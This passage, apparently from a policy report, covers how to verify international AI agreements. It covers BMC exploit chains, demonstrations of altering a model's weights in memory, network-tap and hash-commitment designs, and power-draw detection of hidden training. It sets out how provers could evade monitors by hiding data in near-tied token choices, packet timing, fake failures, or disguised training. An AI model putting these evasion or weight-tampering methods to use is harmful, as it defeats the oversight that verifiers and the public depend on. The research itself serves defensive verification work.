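1. The BMC checked usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake, so its response time revealed how many characters were right.
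2. With a valid username, the researchers could use a weakness known since 2013 to obtain a hash of the password, then guess the password offline.
3. After gaining full access to the BMC, they used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings. This gave them control of the operating system without a password for it.

Secure Boot, which blocks unauthorised start-up software, was off on the test server. The researchers also confirmed that they could switch it off through the BMC. Another flaw let them run their own code on the BMC during login, before it checked any password. American Megatrends has since patched the flaws.

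In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed over a dozen further flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other makers. Its scans also found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Choosing open-source firmware does not avoid the problem, as *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC too. In 2019, the hardware and firmware security firm Eclypsium found that malicious code in a BMC could survive both a reinstallation of the operating system and a change of customer.

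An intruder who gets in this way can also sabotage a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint demonstration with NVIDIA in October of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In a second test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and users would not notice it.

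Operators normally check a model's files before loading them, but International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a sufficiently privileged component can change the weights in memory afterwards. Management processors are among the components that control a running model, though Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the host machine as the easiest target. The two routes are hard to separate because, according to NVIDIA's earlier BMC research, an intruder who controls the BMC may be able to take over the host.

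According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. That answer is reasonable where the protection is on and works. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to deny the host access to their memory, which would stop an attacker who came through the BMC from reading or changing weights there. A cap on outgoing bandwidth would not help against sabotage, because the attacker does not need to send any data out. Through a 1-gigabit port, an attacker could send in new values for a million 8-bit weights in less than a hundredth of a second.

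NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on isolated networks. For a Weight Enclave, this should mean separate management switches inside the boundary, without the GB200 design's connection to shared switches. The link to the building's power and cooling computers needs the same attention. Outside staff could still receive readings through an outward diode, but these would use part of the bandwidth cap. If each of 144 servers sent 100 32-bit readings every second, they would need 460 kilobits per second, nearly half of a 1-megabit-per-second cap. Sending those 100 readings once every ten seconds would reduce this to 46 kilobits per second.

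### The cost to training across several sites

The SL5 rules would make it very difficult to train one model at several sites. Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves cannot connect directly to each other. Anything too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted disks.

A full set of corrections to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is 2 terabytes and would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. A courier who carried it on a disk once a day would average 185 megabits per second, but would allow only about 90 exchanges in a 90-day run, whereas ordinary training involves many thousands.

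As a speculative solution, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites exchange corrections by disk once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and error. This stage may tolerate delays better because the model spends much of its time producing attempts, which each site can do alone. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model with such long gaps between exchanges.

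The corrections could also be compressed. With a thousand times less data, each exchange would take 4.4 hours over the capped link, but the corrections would fill the link and leave no room for the model's answers. A thief could also disguise stolen weights as compressed corrections, since both can look like random numbers. Shipping disks is risky too, because someone could copy an encrypted disk in transit, and the key is short enough to leak under any practical bandwidth cap.

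Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against a state. If they can, the task force might relax the rule on disks. Until then, a company following the draft would have to do each large training run in one facility and supply all the electricity there. It could not use the long-distance links that Microsoft has built to train one model across sites. Meta's one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster is a less clear case, because its buildings are in the same region and the draft allows protected cables between buildings.

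## Recording boundary traffic so that an outsider can check it

If a cluster can communicate only through a few known cables, a full recording of the traffic on those cables includes every input it received and every output it sent. An outside verifier can then check whether the prover's declared work accounts for all of that traffic.

A network tap, which is ordinary equipment, copies the traffic on a cable, usually without disturbing it. According to Cankaya, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to keep the time-stamped records that financial rules require. An AI verifier has a harder task than a financial regulator because it has no right to read the traffic, which contains customers' conversations and the prover's secrets.

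Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the prover keep the traffic data and give the verifier only hashes of it, as commitments. The prover would have to produce the data on request.

### One request through the gateway

Their proposed Secure Gateway Device sits on the frontend connection between the cluster and the outside world. A customer's question to a chatbot would pass through it like this:

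1. The question arrives encrypted. A gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and passes it to the device in readable form.
2. A part of the device called the active warden rewrites any header fields that the sender could choose freely. (A header is the delivery information in front of a packet's content.) The warden also holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
3. A hash processor computes a hash of the content, usually for a group of packets together. It leaves out the headers because operators rarely store them.
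4. The hash goes to the verifier over its own fibre, and both sides note when it arrives. The device adds no time stamp, since the last digits of one could carry a hidden message.
5. The accelerators produce an answer, which passes through the device in the other direction and gets the same treatment.
6. The prover stores the question, the answer and a list of the hashes that cover them.
7. Months later, the verifier picks that hash at random. The prover has to supply data that produce exactly the same hash, and separate machines re-run the model to see whether it gives the recorded answer.

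The two sides have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the cluster sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs both answers to meet a challenge. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work for each check.

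The header fields matter because they can carry a lot of data. A computer that opens a connection can choose the port number more or less freely. A customer who used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 could send about 10 megabytes a day into the cluster at 1,000 requests per second. When the cluster opens the connection, it typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so each connection can carry almost 15 bits.

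The warden sets unused padding to zero, but it can't give every field a fixed value. Attackers can hijack a connection if they can predict its sequence numbers, which keep its packets in order. The warden replaces the sequence and port numbers with random ones and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right place.

### Checking each other without a shared chip

The verifier's hash processor reads the prover's traffic and could leak secrets from it, but a device that the prover controlled could leave incriminating packets out of the record. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to make one for rival states. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

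Cankaya and colleagues instead use passive optical splitters, which give both sides a copy of the same signal. Neither side can alter the other's copy. In the simplest type, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter has no electronics to hide anything in, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The prover reads the hashes through a splitter on the fibre that carries them. Because the prover has its own copy of the traffic, it can recompute every hash and confirm that the verifier's processor sent nothing else. The hashes then pass through the optical converter described earlier, which the prover controls and the verifier checks with another splitter.

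Whoever chose the warden's random numbers could use them to send a message, so the two sides generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it by sending the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other would notice.

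Each side still needs at least one simple processor that it trusts. It is also unclear what should happen when the two sides' processors disagree. Cankaya lists a secure way of raising the alarm as an open problem.

Hashes hide the traffic only if the verifier can't guess it. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible tokens and look for a match. A chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations in a month, enough to guess any sequence of up to six tokens if each token had about 1,000 plausible choices. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per packet or hashing about 100 packets together. Hashing many packets together is safer, because a long standard message, such as a stock refusal, would still be easy to guess if hashed alone.

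### Storage and delay

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. Chat services often send each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so the cluster would send out 40 gigabytes per second. A year of this traffic would come to 1,260 petabytes and fill 45,000 disks. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store a separate hash of every token, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 tokens.

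Cankaya and colleagues call this a pessimistic upper bound. The token makes up only about 1 per cent of the 200 bytes, so a prover who could rebuild the wrappers exactly would need about 13 petabytes. But the estimate allows for only one copy, so a prover who lost a disk would fail any challenge to the records on it. It also ignores inputs, which is reasonable for typed questions but not for a service that receives many images or videos.

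The delay would be small for a chatbot. The two sides prepare the random numbers in advance, so they add no delay. Re-timing would hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token. The answer would start slightly later but then arrive at the usual speed.

Tracking connections may be harder. Cankaya and colleagues cite a switch that tracked 200,000 connections at once and expect this to be more than enough. But at 30 milliseconds per token, each user receives about 33 tokens per second, so 100,000 GPUs at full output would serve about six million users at once. A single device could handle that many only if the gateway combined many users' requests into each connection. They also suggest putting a device at each pod, which would help more because a 576-GPU pod would serve about 35,000 users at a time.

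### The evaluation environment

The hashes show that the prover has not changed its records, but not that the records are true. In Cankaya's working paper, an evaluation environment checks whether they are true. This is the small sealed room of computers mentioned earlier, inside the prover's data centre but behind its own air gap.

The room contains at least three groups of machines. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. The groups come from different supply chains and run different software. The verifier's challenge enters through a data diode. The prover supplies the matching records, and splitters give every group the same input. Each group checks the records against the hash, re-runs the model and looks for violations, such as the use of a model not on an approved list. The groups then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they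 agree.

If the prover can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the prover may have lied or described its settings wrongly, or something may have malfunctioned. They also investigate if the groups of machines give different results.

Re-running a large model takes powerful accelerators, which the verifier may not trust either. The verifier therefore uses a small, simple computer to give the accelerator the question but not the recorded answer, and compares the two answers itself. A tampered accelerator cannot return the expected answer without doing the calculation, because it hasn't received the answer the prover claimed. This builds on Cankaya's earlier proposal, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, to put a tap that passes on only the inputs in front of the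 re-run machine.

Arms control has a precedent on a much smaller scale, a system called CIVET that analysed radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed. An AI evaluation room would have to run entire models and software that changes over time, which gives an attacker far more opportunities.

Cankaya would keep this room's output as short as possible, because a leak of even a few bits could matter. If a record passes, the output is only the hash that the verifier challenged. If it fails, the output can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Small trusted computers would run a program only if both sides had signed it.

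Even short verdicts can leak information. A million separate verdicts a day could carry up to a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, if the verifier got the prover to sign a program that covertly made the verdicts depend on a secret. A single daily verdict for all the checks would reduce this to one bit on any day without failures. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries the two sides should accept. Another open question is whether each data centre should have its own room or several should share one. Separate rooms would mean more rooms to guard, while sharing would mean that encrypted secrets have to travel.

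Cankaya's backup plan would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 10,800 requests a day. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding errors inside such a proof.

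### What random checks would catch

The verifier would re-run only a small sample of the records. Cankaya's reference cluster of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a million checks a day would cover about one request in 17,000. At about 2,000 tokens per request, these checks would occupy about 12 GPUs in each group if re-running were as fast as normal operation.

A prover could replace a few answers with hidden data and hope that the verifier never picks them for checking. The table assumes that each false answer carries 48,000 bits (the size of a 1,000-word text), that the prover sends them all in one day, and that a check always recognises a false answer.

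| Hidden data | False answers needed | Chance that the verifier checks at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-word message | 1 | 0.006% |
| 1 megabyte | 167 | 1% |
| 100 megabytes | 16,667 | 62% |
| A 1-terabyte model | 167 million | Practically 100% |

Random checks would therefore catch anyone who sends out a whole model this way, but would almost certainly miss a single page of results. The risk to the prover grows if the verifier keeps sampling old records. Software in the evaluation environment could also scan every answer for text that looks random, with much less computation than re-running the model. The prover would then have to disguise the data as ordinary prose, which takes more words.

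### Answers that do not reproduce exactly

A more careful prover would try to hide data in answers that pass the checks. Accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the number of requests a chip processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model produces. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the prover can encode a message by choosing between the tokens.

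Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token, based on a method by Rinberg and others that fixes the random numbers the model uses to pick tokens. The table gives their worst-case estimates for 200,000 GPUs, except the packet-count estimate, which is for one 100-gigabit link.

| Where the prover hides data | Amount | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between near-equal tokens | 40 megabits per second | Exact re-runs, or added noise |
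| Order of packets from different users | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 1.9 kilobits per second | A fixed number per connection |
| Fake hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1.2 kilobits per day | Watching the failure rate, or adding fake failures |

At 40 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. A single 576-GPU pod would leak 115 kilobits per second, 23 times the 5 kilobits per second allowed for physical side channels. Until answers can be reproduced exactly, the monitored cable could therefore leak more than the physical side channels. The estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer, so a real leak would probably be smaller.

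Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates a far lower rate of about 100 bits per second through well-controlled frontend taps, and says that the estimate needs testing on real traffic. At that rate, the prover could hide only one bit in every four million tokens on the cluster in the table, which is realistic only if nearly every answer reproduces exactly.

An outsider may be able to reproduce the prover's work. Cankaya argues that the prover can make this possible by recording the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Software can then imitate the original rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not built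 for speed. DeepSeek has also published frontier-model software whose results do not depend on how many requests run together.

Some outgoing data, such as temperature readings, can never be reproduced. If each of a pod's 144 servers sent 100 readings every ten seconds, and the prover could choose the last two bits of each, the readings could carry 2.9 kilobits of hidden data per second. The two sides would need a rule that limits or rounds the readings.

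### Hidden instructions in users' questions

The design has no mechanism to stop hidden messages from entering the cluster. Customers can send any input, so an accomplice posing as a customer could hide a 20-kilobyte program in a photograph. The prover would store the photograph, and rerunning the declared model on it would reproduce the original answer exactly. That check would not reveal that other software in the cluster had read the program and started a secret job.

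The warden could destroy such messages by rewording questions or slightly altering images, but this might make the service worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the idea to future research. Their main defence is to stop the results from getting out. This works against large results but not against the very short ones discussed earlier, since fake hardware failures alone could carry more than 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day. They acknowledge this risk and suggest accounting for what the accelerators were doing, which requires more than a recording of the frontend.

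### Very fast links and encrypted traffic

The gateway is affordable because little data crosses the frontend. Cankaya calculates that a 256-GPU unit sends out less than 1 gigabit of answers per second. Even if total traffic were 100 times the volume of the answers, the parts for taps at a 200,000-GPU site would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the cost of a comparable site.

The links between accelerators carry far more traffic. Those leaving the same 256-GPU unit could carry 205 terabits per second at full load, or 2.2 exabytes a day. According to the storage estimate above, that exceeds what 100,000 GPUs would send through the frontend in a year. These links also cannot tolerate a delay of 10 milliseconds. Cankaya suggests fitting a splitter to every fibre and recording one randomly chosen fibre at a time. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would cost about 0.2 per cent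 of the unit's price.

However, splitting a beam of light weakens it. A splitter that diverts 10 per cent of the light weakens the working link's signal by about 0.5 decibels and gives the recorder a signal 10 decibels weaker than the original. Fast links have little signal to spare, and based on Meta's measurements of its own network, Cankaya expects even this small loss to make more links fail. On the coming generation of 1.6-terabit links, the recorder's signal would be two to five decibels too weak for the best detectors Cankaya found, so it would probably need amplifying.

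Splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect the GPUs within NVIDIA's racks. A tap there would need a modified switch or signal repeater, which would require the manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year of preparation.

Encryption also makes the recorded traffic harder to check. The device can hash encrypted traffic, and the prover can store the keys and give them to the evaluation environment later. If the prover chose the keys freely, the keys could also carry hidden messages, so the two sides might have to generate them together by coin flip. But confidential computing hides its keys even from the operator, so the prover would have no keys to hand over. The simplest solution is to leave the recorded links unencrypted, which removes some of the customer's protection against the operator.

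### If a cable goes unrecorded

Cankaya and colleagues state that their design depends on physical isolation and leave that problem to others. The air gap has to exclude all the hidden signals and stray cables discussed in the two previous sections. Otherwise, the records would look complete and pass every check even if an unrecorded management cable was carrying a secret project's results. One such cable at 1 gigabit per second could carry 25 times as much data as the worst leak in the table. The verifier therefore has to inspect the wiring before the records can prove anything, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

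### What has been built

Many of the parts exist, but nobody appears to have built the whole system.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Splitters and recording taps | Commercial products |
| Fast hashing of traffic | Research designs for reconfigurable chips |
| Active warden | NetWarden, a prototype from Rice University that only one side has to trust |
| Secure Gateway Device | A design and a Python simulation |
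| Exact re-runs | An emulator tested on one small model |
| Evaluation environment | A design |

NetWarden ran on a reprogrammed network switch and handled 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version wired into a simpler chip that is harder to tamper with, but nobody has built one. The Python simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the answer traffic from 100,000 GPUs.

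Amodo Design, an engineering company, has published a technical assessment of network tapping that, according to Cankaya, compares technologies with a focus on signal loss, reliability and delay. When Cankaya wrote the working paper, Amodo was still investigating whether splitters work at the highest speeds under realistic conditions. If they don't, verifiers may have to rely on frontend taps alone for some time. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth between server trays, but this is a different device from a recording tap.

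Amodo has also graded progress in 17 engineering areas that taps and re-runs depend on. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one figure is wrong. The areas not on track include wardens against side channels and the security of the machines that re-run the work.

*Fides* tests some of the methods on simulated workloads. In one demonstration, which used no real accelerators or network traffic, a simulated device hid a training step in work it had declared as answering questions. Each round of random checks had about a 46 per cent chance of catching it, which rises to over 99 per cent after ten rounds.

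Cankaya and colleagues think one server, one gateway device and one checking machine would be enough for a hardware test, and that a small team could build the gateway device in a few months. Attacking it would take different specialists. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to find out which combinations of verification tools survive attack, and at what cost.

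## Where to draw the perimeter and what it lets a verifier conclude

A network tap records only what crosses the perimeter. Work that starts and finishes inside leaves no traffic to check, so the verifier has to decide how much hardware each perimeter should contain. Small perimeters leave little room for hidden work but require more enclosures, taps and inspections. A perimeter around a whole building is much simpler to watch, but a prover could train a large model inside it.

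### Rack, pod, cluster or building

The table shows this choice for a hypothetical site with 100 of NVIDIA's scalable units, or 57,600 GPUs, divided into four clusters. The assumptions are that each GPU produces 1,000 tokens per second, that each token travels in a 200-byte wrapper, and that the network lets every GPU communicate across the site at full speed.

| Perimeter around | Number needed | Answers leaving each one (gigabits per second) | Fast links crossing each one | Work that could stay inside |
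|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rack (72 GPUs) | 800 | 0.1 | 72 | Running a large model, training a small one |
| A pod (576 GPUs) | 100 | 0.9 | 576 | Running several large models, adapting one to new tasks |
| A cluster (14,400 GPUs) | 4 | 23 | 14,400 | A large training run |
| The building (57,600 GPUs) | 1 | 92 | None, if all training stays on site | A larger training run |

If the whole site trains one model, 57,600 fast links cross the perimeters whether the verifier encloses racks, pods or clusters. Only a perimeter around the entire training run keeps them all inside. Smaller perimeters also need more doors, sensors and jammers. They would not need more power filters, probably the largest expense in MIRI's estimate, because each rack has its own power cables anyway.

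A pod is large enough for inference because a modern rack can hold an entire frontier model. Many services use one group of GPUs to process users' questions and another to generate the answers, and pass the stored state of each conversation between them over fast links. MIRI therefore treats two pods as the smallest unit for an efficient service. One pod could suffice if it contained both groups, in which case only questions, answers and occasional files would need to cross its perimeter.

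Pod perimeters let a verifier check whether pods have been training a model together, since training across pods requires far more traffic between them than answering questions does. The perimeters also limit the scale of training inside a single pod, though they do not rule it out. A training run that keeps 128 equal pods busy for two months would take one pod 21 years. This protection weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then after three years one pod could match that run in less than ten months.

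With a single perimeter around the building, a verifier can check what enters and leaves the site, for instance by using the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose. To rule out a secret training run inside, the verifier would also need to tap the fast links, re-run declared work or measure the accelerators.

### Limiting the bandwidth between pods

A verifier can also make training across pods of accelerators impractical by limiting the bandwidth between them, without reading the traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose pods of about 128 GPUs with fast internal connections and a limit of about 1 megabit per second in each direction between pods. Inspectors and cameras would check the network equipment, and the inspectors would not need to see the prover's code.

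The example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of corrections to its weights is about 810 gigabytes, and the pods exchanged a full set every 6.2 seconds. The table compares this traffic with inference traffic.

| Activity | Data rate for each pod |
|---|---|
| Training as Meta did it | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times more compression | 13.1 megabytes per second |
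| Reading users' questions | 85 kilobytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) |

At the proposed limit, training would be roughly 100 times slower, because even a compressed exchange would take 18 hours, while the calculation between exchanges takes about ten minutes. Scher and Thiergart base the two savings of a hundredfold each on separate experiments, mostly with small models, and admit that multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

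The pods could instead divide the model's layers among themselves and send each other only intermediate results. For a model that passes 5,000 numbers per token from layer to layer, the limited link would carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

The limit would slow honest operators, who would need about 75 days to load the Llama model into a pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A dishonest prover could use those full-speed periods to exchange corrections between pods. At Meta's pace, each pod would take about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, whereas the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite tested gaps of up to 500. The pods' models might diverge too much to train well, but a verifier should still record the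 link whenever it runs at full speed.

These figures date from November 2024, and hardware has since become faster. The scalable unit described earlier can produce 9.8 megabits of answers per second, so the limit would have to rise about tenfold. A compressed exchange of the Llama corrections would then take less than two hours. Services that produce images or video would need an even higher limit or separate supervision.

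Changes in training methods could undermine the idea altogether. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating training data, which each pod can do alone, might come to use most of the computing. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way. A government that openly leaves the agreement could also easily remove the limit. The proposal is still one of the more practical ones because it uses mostly existing technology and reveals little about the prover's work. But it works only if the pods have no hidden connections, so they would still need the shielding and inspections that MIRI describes.

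### Should AI have its own buildings?

Inspectors who enter a building to check AI hardware may also see whatever else is there. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI data centres apart from ordinary computing and sensitive military sites. If a hall also contains a military's classified network, a government has a good reason to refuse access, which it could also use as an excuse if it were hiding something. Other power-intensive computing in the same building would also make the building's electricity use harder to interpret.

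Fear of exposing trade secrets has hindered verification before. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper concludes that data centre inspections should cover only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets.

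Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could separate AI facilities within one or two years. That seems optimistic for existing mixed sites, where an operator would have to move machines or find other space for customers. A new site needs its own power connection, cooling and guards, but the extra cost is much smaller for a company already planning a large building just for AI.

The hardware is also hard to divide into AI and non-AI equipment. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD, for example, more than half of the racks hold equipment other than the main GPUs. GPUs can also run scientific simulations, which an agreement might allow. A rule that reserves a building for AI would therefore have to specify which supporting equipment and other uses of GPUs it permits.

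Scher and Thiergart favour putting AI hardware in a few dedicated sites because this would make inspection easier. Owners could keep control of their machines while housing them in shared facilities. But a few large sites are easier targets for spies, saboteurs and missiles, and a country could lose much of its AI capacity in one attack. Governments might resist for that reason alone. They may also want to run AI at military sites, near the classified data it uses. Exempting those sites would give a prover an obvious place to do forbidden work.

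A requirement for separate buildings is therefore easiest to justify for large new AI sites. In an existing building, a separate hall with its own entrance, power supply and network cables would provide much of the benefit. But if the building is on a secret military base, inspectors would still have to pass through the base to reach the hall.

### Recognising work by its power use

A verifier can use the same power measurements that help spies. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. It recognised training largely by the short dip in power when the GPU updates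 the weights.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the others. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of additional weights, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

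A classifier may still miss disguises that nobody thought to test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by training a detector only on permitted GPU states, which were idling, processing prompts and generating answers. The detector flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

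The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because a prover who trains during the part the verifier uses to set the alarm threshold can raise that threshold. Kimpson tested this on the recording in which hidden training looked most like permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest samples made the detector miss all the training in that recording, without raising any alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the detector with known training, and they would need a new recording for each new kind of declared work. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters on one GPU, so it doesn't show how many recordings a commercial service would need.

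A meter for a whole building might also detect a large training run. The accelerators calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange corrections, and this cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and tested a method that tracks its rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

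The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. A cheap meter would be very useful if these results held in a real building, but nobody has tested the method on measured power from a large cluster. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

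### How much hidden work could a power meter miss?

Recognising training is easier than accounting for every calculation, because the prover can change how much energy each calculation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation on an A100 GPU, depending mainly on the numbers involved. A prover could do the declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation might take only 0.51 picojoules.

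The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The upper limit is therefore the smaller of two quantities, one set by energy and the other by time:

β = min[h × (r(high) − r(low)) / r(hidden) + b, (1 − h) × γ]

β is the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format, and *h* is the declared work's share. The three *r* values are the energy figures above. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the machine uses apart from its calculations, and γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. For the A100, *b* is about 0.26 and γ is 2.

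The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16. Even with a perfect power meter, a verifier therefore could not rule out hidden operations totalling about 1.16 times what the machine could perform in 16-bit format over the entire period, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

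This limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the prover at once. The researchers also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 of capacity, so cautious assumptions alone don't explain the problem. The limit fell to 0.059 under their tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. If that figure applied to the imaginary site with 57,600 GPUs, the hidden work could still equal the output of about 3,400 of them.

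### Shielding moves the sensors indoors

The defences described earlier would hide some of this evidence from a sensor outside the perimeter. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal below 20 kilohertz. Commercial power filters made to TEMPEST standards typically still pass kilohertz signals, so a probe outside the filter might lose only part of the detail that distinguishes workloads. The random noise MIRI would add to each power cable could obscure the rest. Metal walls would block radio emissions.

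The slow rhythm of a large training run would pass through such a filter, because it is a gradual rise and fall in mains power use. Batteries or capacitors between the racks and the meter could weaken it, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage would erase it. A verifier can't treat such equipment as proof of bad faith, because operators and electricity networks have good reasons to smooth the power use of AI clusters.

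The remedy is to put the verifier's sensors inside the shielding, between the accelerators and any equipment that smooths their power use, although the sensors are harder to protect there. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. With one probe per GPU, the hypothetical site would need 57,600 probes.

A probe inside the perimeter could also be used to spy on the prover. Maia and colleagues recovered a network's architecture with a $3 sensor placed beside a GPU's power cable. The prover would therefore want the readings to stay on site, with only a short verdict leaving through the monitored connection. The prover could also demand a slower probe. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced its sampling rate from 10 million readings per second to about 39,000. Nobody appears to have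 worked out whether a probe can be slow enough to protect the architecture and still reliably detect disguised training.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states combine power sensors with other sources of evidence. It proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The last column of the table adds how each layer depends on a physical perimeter.

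| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness | Dependence on a perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what a chip did | Chips may be insecure, and suppliers untrustworthy | Needs protection from tampering |
| Network taps | Copies of traffic to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Fails if data can bypass the taps |
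| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total work to compare with the declarations | Unsolved technical problems | Fails if the sensors miss a power supply or the prover can alter them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | None |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions or admissions | People may lie successfully | None |
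| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check it | None |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. This claim is more convincing for the three layers that rely on people than for the three technical ones. Taps and sensors both need a secure place to re-run declared work, and one unguarded door could let a prover tamper with chips, cables and meters. Chip security has also looked weaker since Chuang and colleagues forged attestations with cheap equipment later in 2025. A verifier should therefore not multiply the chances of evading each technical layer as if the layers failed independently.

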